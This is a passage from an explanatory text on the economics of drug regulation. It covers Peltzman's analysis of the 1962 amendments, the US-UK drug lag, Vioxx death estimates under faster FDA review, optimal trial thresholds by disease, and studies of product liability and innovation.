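To work out how many there would have been without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain total number of drugs on the market, which grows with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between that total and the number they have already introduced:

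new drugs this year = a + b × prescriptions + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already introduced

The equation uses the logarithms of three-year averages of prescriptions and spending, centred two years earlier because a drug took about two years to develop. Peltzman fitted it to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962. He estimated k at 0.67, which means companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year, and the equation explained 80 per cent of the variation in new drugs. With the actual prescriptions and spending after 1962, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, but 16 appeared. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the amendments.

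Losing 25 drugs a year would be a gain if most of them were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, sales of their new drugs would have dropped as doctors learned from experience. But drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories after four years as after one, 8.3 per cent, at a slightly lower relative price.

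He then valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. The new drugs introduced in a single year gave buyers a surplus of about $52 million a year before the amendments and $10 million a year after them. The $42 million loss recurs for as long as the drugs would have been in use, and its present value at a 10 per cent discount rate is $420 million. After adjusting for changes in demand over time, Peltzman estimated the loss at $300–400 million for each year's new drugs.

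The savings on ineffective drugs were much smaller. The small fall in demand over four years suggests that buyers had wasted only about $0.4 million in a drug's first year. Peltzman also tried a harsher test, based on the American Medical Association's guide to drugs and pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribed. The table shows the resulting balance for 1970.

| Effect of the amendments | Millions of dollars a year |
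|---|---|
| Benefits lost because there were fewer new drugs | −300 to −400 |
| Less waste on ineffective drugs, on the harsher test | at most +50 to +75 |
| Higher prices because new drugs competed less with old ones | about −50 |

Peltzman compared the net effect to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on the roughly $5 billion a year that Americans spent on prescription drugs.

The result depends on doctors being able to tell, within four years of prescribing a drug, whether it works. If they could not tell, a steady market share shows only that they had not changed their minds. Peltzman had some evidence that they could, since the 16 drugs from 1960–62 listed as doubtful in the medical association's guide lost about 13 per cent of their market share a year.

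The guide also contains evidence that the law screened drugs better than Peltzman allowed. The guide cast doubt on 16 of the 80 drugs it covered from 1960–62 (20 per cent), but on only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70 (10 per cent). Peltzman thought the difference too uncertain to rely on, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. He concluded that the amendments had done little more than an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have. But with so few drugs, the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

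The 1973 article does not estimate the law's effect on drug safety. Peltzman left that to a separate study and reported only its conclusion that counting unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the balance of the law's benefits and costs worse. Writers still overlook this, as when *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) cites the 1973 article for the finding that the law had not measurably improved drug safety.

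### Other explanations for the fall

The number of new drugs a year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the 1962 amendments. Peltzman's equation accounts for nearly all of this fall, because companies had introduced so many drugs in the 1950s that the gap left to fill was small. The equation also predicts that the number would have recovered after 1962 without the law, and the estimated loss of 25 drugs a year depends on that recovery. Compared with the low of 27, the later average of 16 is a loss of 11 drugs a year. The forecast is based on only 15 observations.

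Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that Peltzman's equation contains only influences on demand, so anything that made drugs harder to discover after 1962 would look like an effect of the law. They discussed several possibilities. The FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued that research opportunities had dwindled because antibiotics, tranquillizers and diuretics had left fewer gaps to fill. Others thought that companies would have adopted more elaborate safety tests anyway, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so much that they would have become more cautious even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

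The FDA also said that the number of important new drugs had held steady and that only minor ones had disappeared. A count of new drugs cannot test this, because it gives a cure for tuberculosis the same weight as the tenth antihistamine. Grabowski and colleagues instead compared sales in each drug's first three years. The 233 new chemical entities of 1957–61 had average sales of $1.7 million a year each, and the 76 of 1967–71 had $3.2 million. This increase gives the FDA's argument some support. But new drugs' share of all drug sales fell from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent, so the drugs that disappeared were not all minor.

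Martin Baily had already tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of dwindling research opportunities. In a 1972 study, he modeled the number of new drugs per research dollar using the 1962 law and the number of drugs introduced in recent years, on the theory that recent discoveries leave less to find. Both seemed to matter, and the law appeared to have more than tripled the cost of a new drug. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of past discoveries disappeared. American data alone could not settle the question, so they turned to Britain.

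### Britain as a comparison

Britain had a strong drug industry, similar medical standards and direct experience of thalidomide. Until 1963 its main checks on safety came after a drug was on sale. It then set up a committee to review safety beforehand, but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. If research opportunities had run out or thalidomide had made everyone cautious, drug innovation should have suffered in Britain too.

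*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that reached the two markets from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of those that reached both countries at different dates, about twice as many appeared first in Britain as in the United States. The gap was widest for heart, stomach and lung drugs, diuretics and antibacterials. Wardell and Lasagna reported that the United States was the fifty-first country to get rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, and the fifty-sixth to get cromolyn sodium, which prevents asthma attacks.

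They also tried to estimate how many deaths one delay had caused. Britain approved a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, which is much less dangerous in an overdose than a barbiturate, about five years before the United States did. Over a period of that length, at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills. Based on how quickly New Zealand's doctors had switched to the safer pill, Wardell and Lasagna thought a third of these deaths, about 1,200, were preventable. The estimate assumes that the people who died would have been as likely to switch as anyone else, but it still illustrates how a strict rule on new drugs can lead to deaths by leaving people on older, more dangerous ones.

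Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, found that Britain, which approved drugs faster than the United States, suffered more injuries from new drugs, but that these were a very small part of all the harm that drugs caused. He concluded that Britain had gained on balance, but noted that researchers had few ways to measure a drug's benefit to a whole population.

Some entries in this account are debatable. Britain had clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, four years before the United States. Wardell and Lasagna called this a distinct medical advantage if the drug prevented vascular disease, but they acknowledged that a large American trial had found no support for using it in patients who had already had a coronary occlusion. Earlier access helps patients only if the drug works, and the American law required companies to prove that. Wardell and Lasagna also left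 out a rise in asthma deaths among young people in Britain in the 1960s because the drugs involved were not new. Researchers linked the rise to overuse of inhalers, and one theory blamed a high-strength inhaler that companies sold in Britain but never applied to sell in the United States.

Britain also collected reports of side effects after approval far more thoroughly than the United States did, and had 80 part-time doctors follow up selected cases. Wardell's comparison therefore does not show how Britain's looser entry rule would have performed without this closer surveillance.

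The lag lasted well beyond the 1960s. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the United States was still an average of 1.9 years behind Britain in both halves of the decade from 1978. *The drug lag issue*, an international review, found that most studies also reported long delays in Sweden and Norway.

Wardell's comparisons do not show how much of the fall in American innovation the law caused. Grabowski and colleagues estimated the law's share by measuring research productivity, which they defined as the number of new chemical entities that a country's laboratories discovered and brought to its own market per dollar spent on research about five years earlier.

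| New drugs per million dollars of research (1963 prices) | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | 1970–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| United Kingdom | 0.408 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. More detailed regressions gave similar results. The amendments raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total rise in cost.

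Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall in new drugs to the law. Grabowski and colleagues attributed a large minority of the rise in costs to it, and the rest to causes that also affected Britain. Their method is much less vulnerable to the objections about research opportunities and thalidomide, so it is the better guide to how much regulation mattered. However, Peltzman counted new drugs, while Grabowski and colleagues measured new drugs per research dollar, which leaves out any effect of the law on how much companies spent on research.

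The British comparison is a form of difference-in-differences, but Grabowski and colleagues had British productivity figures for only two years before the law, too few to check whether the two countries had been moving in parallel. The biases they could identify mostly make the law's effect look too small, because the American rules also raised costs for British companies that wanted to sell in America, and Britain tightened its own rules in 1963. Britain's adoption of an efficacy requirement in 1971 offers a rough check with the countries' roles reversed. Between 1966–70 and 1970–74, British productivity fell by 58 per cent and American productivity by only 26 per cent.

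### The cost of delaying a vaccine

These studies mostly average over ordinary drugs, but the harm from a delay depends on how much good the drug would have done in the meantime. Wardell and Lasagna cite Peltzman's estimate that delaying the first three effective tuberculosis drugs by two years would have cost $2 billion and caused 13,000 deaths. A two-year delay to another antihistamine would have done very little harm.

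Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, applied this reasoning to the Covid-19 vaccines. The 2021 working-paper version estimates the cost to the United States of a six-month delay. The simplest calculation counts only deaths. If Covid kills 500,000 people a year and a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of those deaths, a six-month delay leads to 225,000 more deaths. Mulligan valued each life at $2.1 million, well below the usual figure of about $10 million, because most of those who died were old or already ill. The total cost is $0.47 trillion.

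This leaves out what people gave up to avoid infection, such as work, schooling and medical appointments. Mulligan estimated that a complete shutdown of non-essential activity would cost $4.3 trillion over six months and reduce private production by about 25 per cent. He then scaled that cost down according to how much production a vaccine might restore. The ranges in the table reflect different assumptions about how far deaths would fall once people resumed normal life.

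| Production restored by the vaccine | Cost of avoiding infection (trillions of dollars) | Cost of deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 0.51 | 0.17–0.35 | 0.68–0.86 |
| 5 per cent | 0.85 | 0.17–0.35 | 1.02–1.20 |
| 10 per cent | 1.70 | 0.17–0.35 | 1.87–2.05 |

After adjusting for inflation, even the lowest total is hundreds of times the annual loss Peltzman estimated. Mulligan describes the costs of approval rules as having a "fat right tail", meaning a few rare cases may account for much of the total. Severe pandemics happen once or twice a century, and none happened in the years Peltzman studied. An average over years without one would therefore understate the cost of slow approval.

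The six months is an assumption, not an estimate of how long the FDA held the vaccines up. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and the FDA authorized it on 18 December, after trials in the intervening months showed that it was about 90 per cent effective. A regulator deciding before the results came in would have had to multiply the benefit by the chance that the vaccine worked, and subtract the harm it might do if it was unsafe. Mulligan's figures are best read as the loss from delaying a product already known to be very good. They are a strong reason to review such products quickly, but a much weaker reason to demand less evidence about products whose value is still unknown.

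### One tightening and the shape of the curve

Peltzman compared welfare under the 1938 and 1962 drug rules and estimated that it was lower under the 1962 rules. If he is right and welfare follows an inverted U, the best rule was less strict than the 1962 rules but could still have been stricter than the 1938 rules. For example, if welfare was 100 under the old law and 93 under the new one, it might have been 104 under a law that required proof of efficacy but kept a deadline for the FDA. The amendments introduced their changes together, so we cannot tell from the data which of them reduced welfare.

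Grabowski and colleagues came closest to tracing a curve relating stringency to innovation. In one version of their analysis, they measured stringency by the FDA's average approval time, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967. Each doubling of approval time was associated with about 27 per cent fewer new drugs per research dollar. But their equation, like Jaffe and Palmer's, could not have revealed a peak, and it describes innovation rather than welfare.

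Researchers could estimate the benefits that the law delayed because other countries had the drugs, but they could see less of the harm it prevented. British records show what happened when patients took drugs that Americans could not get, but not what would have happened with drugs that companies abandoned everywhere because they could not meet the American requirements. Rare disasters can also account for much of the harm. Thalidomide injured thousands of children in a few years, and a decade of British data without a second thalidomide is little evidence of how often one would occur under looser rules. The 1938 law did keep thalidomide off the American market, which is some evidence that the older rules could stop a disaster, but it is a single case. Researchers got direct evidence on harm only after the FDA sped up its reviews in the 1990s.

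## Faster drug review after 1992, Vioxx and the cost of errors

In 1992, thirty years after tightening its drug rules, the United States changed them again to make the FDA decide faster. Companies still had to prove that a drug was safe and effective. The change let economists weigh the benefits of speed against deaths from drugs that the FDA had approved and companies later withdrew, and their answer depends largely on one painkiller, Vioxx.

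### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the late 1980s a typical new drug took more than 12 years to get from its first synthesis to approval, including 2.6 years of FDA review. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 aimed to shorten this review. Companies pay the FDA a fee with each application and annual fees for their factories and products. The application fee was $100,000 in 1993 and $573,500 by 2004. In return, the FDA agreed to review 90 per cent of "priority" applications, for drugs that seem to offer a significant advance, within six months, and 90 per cent of the rest within 12 months, which Congress later cut to 10 months.

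By the deadline, the FDA must approve the drug, refuse it, or send a letter listing what the company must put right, so final approval can come much later. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) reports that the average approval time still fell, from 28.2 months in 1987–92 to 18.6 months under the first version of the act and 16.1 months under its 1997 renewal. Approval times had already been falling by about 2 per cent a year before the act. The decline sped up to 9 or 10 per cent a year at first, then slowed to about 5 per cent.

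The fees also paid for more reviewers. By 2006 they supplied 42.5 per cent of the budget of the FDA's drug centre, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Most of the growth went into shortening reviews, and the National Academies worried that the centre lacked the resources to detect the risks of new drugs promptly. The act therefore sped up reviews without a matching increase in checks after approval.

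### What the faster reviews were worth

Philipson and colleagues estimated the value of faster review. They used data on 662 drugs to work out how long each review would have taken without the act. For the 284 drugs with sales data, they then shifted all sales later by the estimated delay. They converted the lost sales into benefits to companies and patients, under different assumptions about how much of a drug's value its maker captures in the price.

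Discounted at 3 per cent a year, sales were worth $1,149 billion with the act and $1,134 billion without it. The difference of 1.3 per cent equals the loss from postponing all sales by about five months. With the benefits to patients added, the total gain came to $18–31 billion. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), put it at $14–31 billion. The method assumes that a delay postpones a drug's benefits without destroying any. If a newer drug would have replaced it on the same date regardless of the delay, the loss would have been larger.

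The gain can also be expressed in years of life. The 2005 version of the paper by Philipson and colleagues gives 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, which is the dollar gain divided by $100,000, an assumed value for a year of life. The estimate does not come from counting patients who lived longer. Philipson and colleagues also considered a value of $300,000, which reduces the gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years.

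To estimate the most harm the act could plausibly have done, Philipson and colleagues looked at the nine drugs that companies had submitted under it and that left the market for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine without the act, and that none had helped any patients. The deaths reported to the FDA for these drugs totaled 3,252, a loss of 55,601 life-years. Vioxx accounted for 1,349 of the deaths.

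*Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) compares a gain of $18–31 billion from the act with a cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion. On these figures the act was a clear success if a year of life is worth $100,000, since the gain is three to six times the loss. At $300,000 per life-year, the low estimate of the gain, 60,000 life-years, only just exceeds the loss.

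Philipson and colleagues called their estimate of the harm an extreme upper bound. That fairly describes how they assigned blame, but their death count came from a database that was not designed to count deaths.

### Counting the deaths from Vioxx

Doctors, patients and companies send the FDA a report when they suspect that a drug has hurt someone. These reports are good for spotting an unusual injury, such as liver failure in a healthy young person, but bad for measuring how often a drug does harm, because most cases are never reported. Reviews of such systems have put the unreported share at 94 per cent for some kinds of drug, and the FDA warns against using its reports to calculate how common an event is.

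Voluntary reporting was especially poorly suited to detecting the harm from Vioxx. Merck began selling the drug for arthritis in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after evidence that it caused heart attacks. Many people with arthritis are old, and heart attacks are common among old people, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one.

Patient records avoid this problem because researchers can compare how often heart attacks happen with and without the drug. David Graham, a drug-safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues used records from 1999 to 2001 for members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health-care company, to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on other anti-inflammatory painkillers. They applied the extra risk to the number of Vioxx prescriptions nationwide and estimated 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease, of which 44 per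 cent were fatal.

Putting these deaths into the calculation by Philipson and colleagues takes four steps:

- Multiplying the cases by 44 per cent gives 38,720 to 61,600 deaths.
- Each death costs 16.2 years of life, which is the average that Philipson and colleagues had found for Vioxx.
- Valuing each year at $100,000 or $300,000, and discounting to 1992 at 3 or 9 per cent, gives a cost of $32–232 billion.
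- Subtracting this from the largest estimate of the act's benefit, $31 billion, leaves a net loss of $1–201 billion.

| Vioxx only | Voluntary reports | Patient records, low estimate | Patient records, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost | 21,815 | 627,264 | 997,920 |
| Cost in billions of dollars | 1–5 | 32–146 | 51–232 |

The loss of $1 billion is the result most favourable to the act, because it combines the lowest cost with the highest benefit. It also discounts the harm at 9 per cent and the benefit at only 3 per cent. Discounting both at 3 per cent, valuing a year of life at $100,000 and using the low estimate of deaths gives a loss of about $18 billion. On the same assumptions, about 25,000 deaths from Vioxx would cancel the gain of $31 billion. The act would then have done net harm if people reported fewer than one in 18 of the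 deaths, and net good if they reported more.

There are two serious objections. The first is that the number of deaths is uncertain. Sandra Kweder, a senior doctor at the FDA, said of Graham's estimate, "These are not real deaths", meaning that they came from a mathematical model with many assumptions. A small error in the extra risk becomes a large error when multiplied by millions of prescriptions, and Kaiser's patients may differ from other Americans. But the case for stricter air pollution rules also rests on modelled estimates of deaths, and a count that misses most deaths is no more accurate.

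The stronger objection is that the FDA might well have approved Vioxx under the old timetable too. If it had done so a year later and Merck had still withdrawn the drug in 2004, patients would have taken Vioxx for about four years instead of five. The act would then be responsible for roughly a fifth of the deaths, or 7,700 to 12,300. These deaths would cost $10–15 billion at $100,000 per year of life and $29–46 billion at $300,000. Since the estimated benefit was $14–31 billion, the act could have done net good or net harm. But if the danger only came to light after Vioxx had been on sale for a certain time, approving the drug later would also have delayed its withdrawal, and about as many people would have died.

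The evidence shows that one widely used drug could cause as much harm as faster approval of nearly 300 drugs did good, but not that the act did more harm than good. Mulligan argued that rare cases such as a pandemic vaccine may account for most of the harm from slow approval, and Vioxx suggests that rare cases may also account for most of the harm from mistaken approval.

### Did faster review make drugs riskier?

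The Vioxx case is not enough to tell whether faster review was to blame, since the FDA also approved dangerous drugs when it was slow. Companies later withdrew 2 to 3 per cent of approved drugs for safety reasons, both before and after the act. Philipson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two periods, but they acknowledged that with so few withdrawals their test would probably have missed a real one. Wolfe (2014) reported newer research that found safety withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, had become more common since the act.

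Grabowski and Wang explained in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* why theory cannot settle whether faster review makes drugs less safe. Reviewers with less time will probably miss more problems, which raises the risk to patients. But the fees also paid for more reviewers, who can find more problems in the same number of months.

The best way to test whether faster review is linked to more harm is to compare many drugs. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, related the length of each drug's review to the number of serious reactions reported afterwards, adjusting for how many people took the drug, their age and illness, and how novel the drug was. AHRQ, the health-research agency that helped to fund the work, summarises the results in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. The 310 drugs, approved from 1990 to 2001, led to 96,751 reports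 of serious reactions within two years, including 17,797 deaths. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 per cent more serious reactions and 11 per cent more deaths.

Grabowski and Wang used a similar method to study 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions or hospitalizations. In one version of the analysis, they did find a significant link between shorter reviews and deaths. A review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year, about 10 per cent of the average of 12 and close to Olson's figure. But the link disappeared when they used the logarithm of review time, which reduces the influence of a few extremely long reviews.

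The two results are closer than they look. Olson's sample began in 1990, and drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 took an average of 31 months to review, compared with under 17 months for those approved from 1996. Grabowski and Wang left out drugs from 1990 and 1991, so they had fewer slow reviews to compare with the fast ones, which makes an effect harder to detect. They also measured use by sales, whereas Olson used a household survey. Both studies relied on voluntary reports, but this matters less here than in the Vioxx calculation. If doctors report 5 per cent of reactions to every drug, a 12 per cent rise in reports still means a 12 per cent rise in reactions. Voluntary reporting would matter if doctors were more likely to report reactions to drugs that the FDA had approved quickly.

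The comparison is also difficult because the FDA decides how long to spend on each drug. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, pointed out that if the agency spends longer on drugs that look dangerous, longer reviews will be associated with more adverse reactions, which would hide some of the harm from faster review. The comparison can also mislead when a review is slow for reasons unrelated to safety. The abortion pill mifepristone waited 54 months amid political controversy and had an unusually high number of adverse reaction reports per unit sold, partly because each patient takes only one pill.

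The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied the effect of deadlines by comparing drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline with drugs that it approved earlier or after the deadline. The drugs approved just before the deadline had up to five times the rate of later withdrawals or serious safety warnings. Among them were Vioxx and three others that companies withdrew: the painkiller Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. The difficulty of the applications doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the drugs that missed the deadline should then have done at least as badly. The pattern fits reviewers rushing to resolve their last doubts. A study of average review times could therefore find little effect even if the deadlines did harm.

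Grabowski and Wang do agree with Olson that faster review had another drawback. While the drug lag lasted, reactions in Europe could warn American doctors. Grabowski and Wang found that a drug on sale abroad for 12 months before its American launch had about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions a year than one launched first in the United States. The average drug had 60. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, also found fewer reactions to drugs with more foreign experience. The drug lag therefore shifted some of the harm from American patients to foreign ones. Americans lost some of this protection as the share of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 28 per cent before the act to 50 per cent after 1997.

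Olson also found that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad, which seems to contradict this. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggested that companies may launch their riskier drugs in other countries first. If so, where a drug is launched first depends partly on how safe its maker thinks it is, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of American rules.

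On balance, faster review probably made new drugs somewhat riskier, particularly when reviewers faced a deadline. These studies do not show whether the extra risk was worth taking, because they measure adverse reactions but not the drugs' benefits to patients.

### Calculating the best threshold

One group of researchers has tried to calculate how strict drug approval should be, taking into account both false approvals, where a useless drug looks good in a trial by luck, and false rejections, where a good drug looks useless. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors respectively, though Viscusi and Zeckhauser use the labels the other way round.

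In a standard trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers compute a score for how much better the new-drug group did, relative to what chance alone would produce. The usual pass mark is 1.96, which a useless drug exceeds only 2.5 per cent of the time. Lowering the pass mark lets through more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones. A bigger trial reduces both errors, but exposes more patients to a drug that may not work and makes everyone else wait longer.

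Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, noted that medicine took its usual standard from industries such as manufacturing, where a wrong decision has much less serious consequences. They looked for the pass mark and trial size that minimize the expected harm to patients, measured from 0 for full health to 1 for death. A useless drug does 0.07 of harm to each patient who takes it, the average for the side effects of medical treatment in the United States. For rejecting a good drug, they set the harm to each patient equal to the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability. Severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which many people live with for years.

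A simplified version shows how the two costs set the threshold. Take a trial with 1,345 patients in each half, which is enough to miss a good drug 10 per cent of the time at the usual pass mark. Suppose that the drug is as likely to work as not, that 10,000 patients are waiting for the result, and that harm during the trial is small enough to ignore. The expected harm is then

10,000 × (½ × 0.07 × chance of false approval + ½ × severity × chance of false rejection)

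For pancreatic cancer, the usual standard gives 10,000 × (½ × 0.07 × 0.025 + ½ × 0.71 × 0.10), or about 364. Other pass marks give the results below.

| Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting a good drug | Expected harm, pancreatic cancer | Expected harm, prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 643 | 49 |
| 2.5% (usual standard) | 10% | 364 | 34 |
| 4% | 6.8% | 255 | 31 |
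| 10% | 2.5% | 124 | 41 |
| 18% | 1% | 99 | 66 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 117 | 106 |

Harm falls and then rises in both of the last two columns, so each disease has an optimal strictness. The optimal false-approval rate is about 18 per cent for pancreatic cancer and about 4 per cent for prostate cancer. Patients with pancreatic cancer lose much less from a useless drug than from the rejection of a good one, so it makes sense to accept many false approvals.

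The full calculation also sets the size of the trial. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each half and a false-approval rate of 27.9 per cent, more than ten times the usual 2.5 per cent. For prostate cancer, it has 2,414 in each half and a rate of 1.2 per cent. A revised version of the paper under the same title (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

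If the trial stays at the size in the table, with 1,345 patients in each half, the usual standard is slightly too strict even for prostate cancer. The 1.2 per cent figure does not show that the FDA is too lenient, because it is for a trial almost twice as large, which can be strict about useless drugs and still miss a good one less than 2 per cent of the time.

Montazerhodjat and Lo did the same for 25 leading causes of death. For 20 of them the best rate was above 2.5 per cent, and for cirrhosis of the liver it was 16.6 per cent. The five exceptions, including diabetes and breast cancer, were diseases with millions of patients and low average severity. One standard for every disease is therefore too strict for some patients and too lenient for others.

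The figures depend on uncertain assumptions. If one drug in five works rather than one in two, the optimum in the simplified version falls from 18 to 9 per cent for pancreatic cancer and from 4 to 1.6 per cent for prostate cancer, which would make the usual standard too lenient for prostate cancer. Broad categories also combine patients with different optimums. Later calculations with the same method gave 20.4 per cent for a trial in advanced prostate cancer and 0.9 per cent for one in early-stage disease. The method also ignores how companies would respond. If the FDA approved more than a quarter of ineffective drugs for a disease, companies would have good reason to submit weak candidates.

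The calculation also doesn't fit Vioxx well, because it concerns drugs that don't work. Vioxx did relieve pain, so it would have passed a stricter test of effectiveness. Its danger was a side effect that was hard to distinguish from ordinary heart disease, and the calculation allows for side effects only as an average over all treatments.

### Visible and invisible errors

In the simplified trial, with even odds that the drug works, the usual false-approval rate of 2.5 per cent is best only if approving a useless drug harms each patient three times as much as rejecting a good one. The estimates that Montazerhodjat and Lo used for pancreatic cancer suggest that approving a useless drug does about a tenth as much harm as rejecting a good one.

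Viscusi and Zeckhauser argued that people generally judge harm they cause more severely than harm they fail to prevent. Suppose a drug would save 15 patients in 100 and kill 10. A regulator who wanted to maximize survival would approve it, since five more patients would live. A regulator who counted each death from the drug as 1.5 deaths would be indifferent, and one who counted it as two would reject the drug. Viscusi and Zeckhauser thought that deaths caused by a drug and deaths it would have prevented should count equally.

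Regulators also have a personal reason to lean towards rejection, because the victims of a harmful drug can be identified, hire lawyers and get newspaper coverage, while nobody counts the victims of a delay. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training course for FDA officials in the early 1980s, they asked why the officials were reluctant to act on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

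The same caution appears outside the FDA. Viscusi gave 91 American state judges a choice between two versions of a drug for medical scans. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. The new drug had the lower expected risk, yet 57 per cent of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected a company to face more liability if a patient died from a drug whose risks were uncertain.

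Patients can change this balance by drawing attention to the harm caused by slow approvals. In October 1988 AIDS activists, including people dying while they waited for treatment, held a protest at the FDA called "Seize Control of the FDA". Two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. This suggests that the agency's caution varies with who is able to complain, which is a poor guide to where caution is most useful.

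An aversion to uncertain risks is particularly harmful when a regulator can learn from experience and reverse a decision. Viscusi and Zeckhauser gave an example in which a patient needs treatment in two periods. The old treatment works half the time. The new one's success rate is unknown, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so it also works half the time on average. If the patient tries the new treatment and it works, the chance that it will work again rises to two-thirds, so the patient should continue. If it fails, the patient can switch back. This strategy gives about 1.08 successful periods on average, compared with 1 for staying on the old treatment. The gain comes entirely from what the patient learns, and it would be far larger for a drug with many thousands of future users.

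Viscusi and Zeckhauser concluded that if hardly any approved drugs have to be withdrawn, the FDA is almost certainly too strict. That follows if harmful drugs are withdrawn quickly, before they do much damage. But Merck sold Vioxx for about five years, and if the estimates from patient records are right, voluntary reports had captured fewer than 4 per cent of the deaths. The case for approving uncertain drugs early therefore depends on a good system for detecting harm afterwards.

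## Product liability and the approval of medical devices

Drug regulators act mainly before a product goes on sale, while product liability works afterwards, through the courts. The prospect of lawsuits gives companies a reason to design safer products, but it can also deter them from launching a product at all. Economists can measure the stringency of liability as the amount a company expects to pay in claims and insurance per dollar of sales. Because this measure is continuous, they can look for an inverted U instead of only comparing two regimes.

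### A curve that rises and falls

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, came closest to finding an optimal stringency. They studied large American manufacturers in the early 1980s and related each company's research spending, as a share of sales, to its expected liability costs. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. At their average level, liability costs were associated with 15 per cent higher research intensity. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with American courts' growing readiness to hold companies liable for dangerous designs as well as manufacturing defects. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes a similar curve from another study with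 Moore that used a different measure of innovation.

Meyers and de Streel's explanation for an inverted U also applies to liability, with the cost of claims in place of the cost of compliance. Viscusi's example from the strict end of the curve is the drug company G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its Copper-7 contraceptive device against four lawsuits. The device brought in only $11 million a year, and Searle stopped selling it.

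The 15 per cent figure does not show where research peaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that liability costs of x per cent of sales raise research by 20x − 5x² per cent.

| Liability cost (% of sales) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in research (%) | 0 | +15 | +20 | +15 | 0 | −25 |

Research peaks when liability costs are 2 per cent and falls below its no-liability level only when they pass 4 per cent. Companies with costs of 1 per cent and 3 per cent both do 15 per cent more research than they would with no liability, but stricter liability would increase research at the company paying 1 per cent and reduce it at the company paying 3 per cent. So liability can increase research at the average company even when it is stricter than the level that maximizes research.

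Viscusi and Moore estimated that ten industry groups were at or near the level where further increases in liability would reduce innovation. The evidence for the falling side of the curve therefore comes from the industries with the highest costs, at the edge of the data, where Lind and Mehlum's test is hardest to pass.

A bigger problem is that Viscusi and Moore compared different companies over the same few years, so research could be raising liability costs rather than the reverse. Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change or many patents have higher liability costs relative to sales, and thinks this is because courts dislike novel products. If new products attract lawsuits, companies that do more research will have higher liability costs even if liability does nothing to encourage research. The fall in research at high liability costs could be misleading too, because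 a company whose sales collapse will have high liability costs relative to sales and may also have little money for research. Viscusi accepted that cause and effect were hard to separate here.

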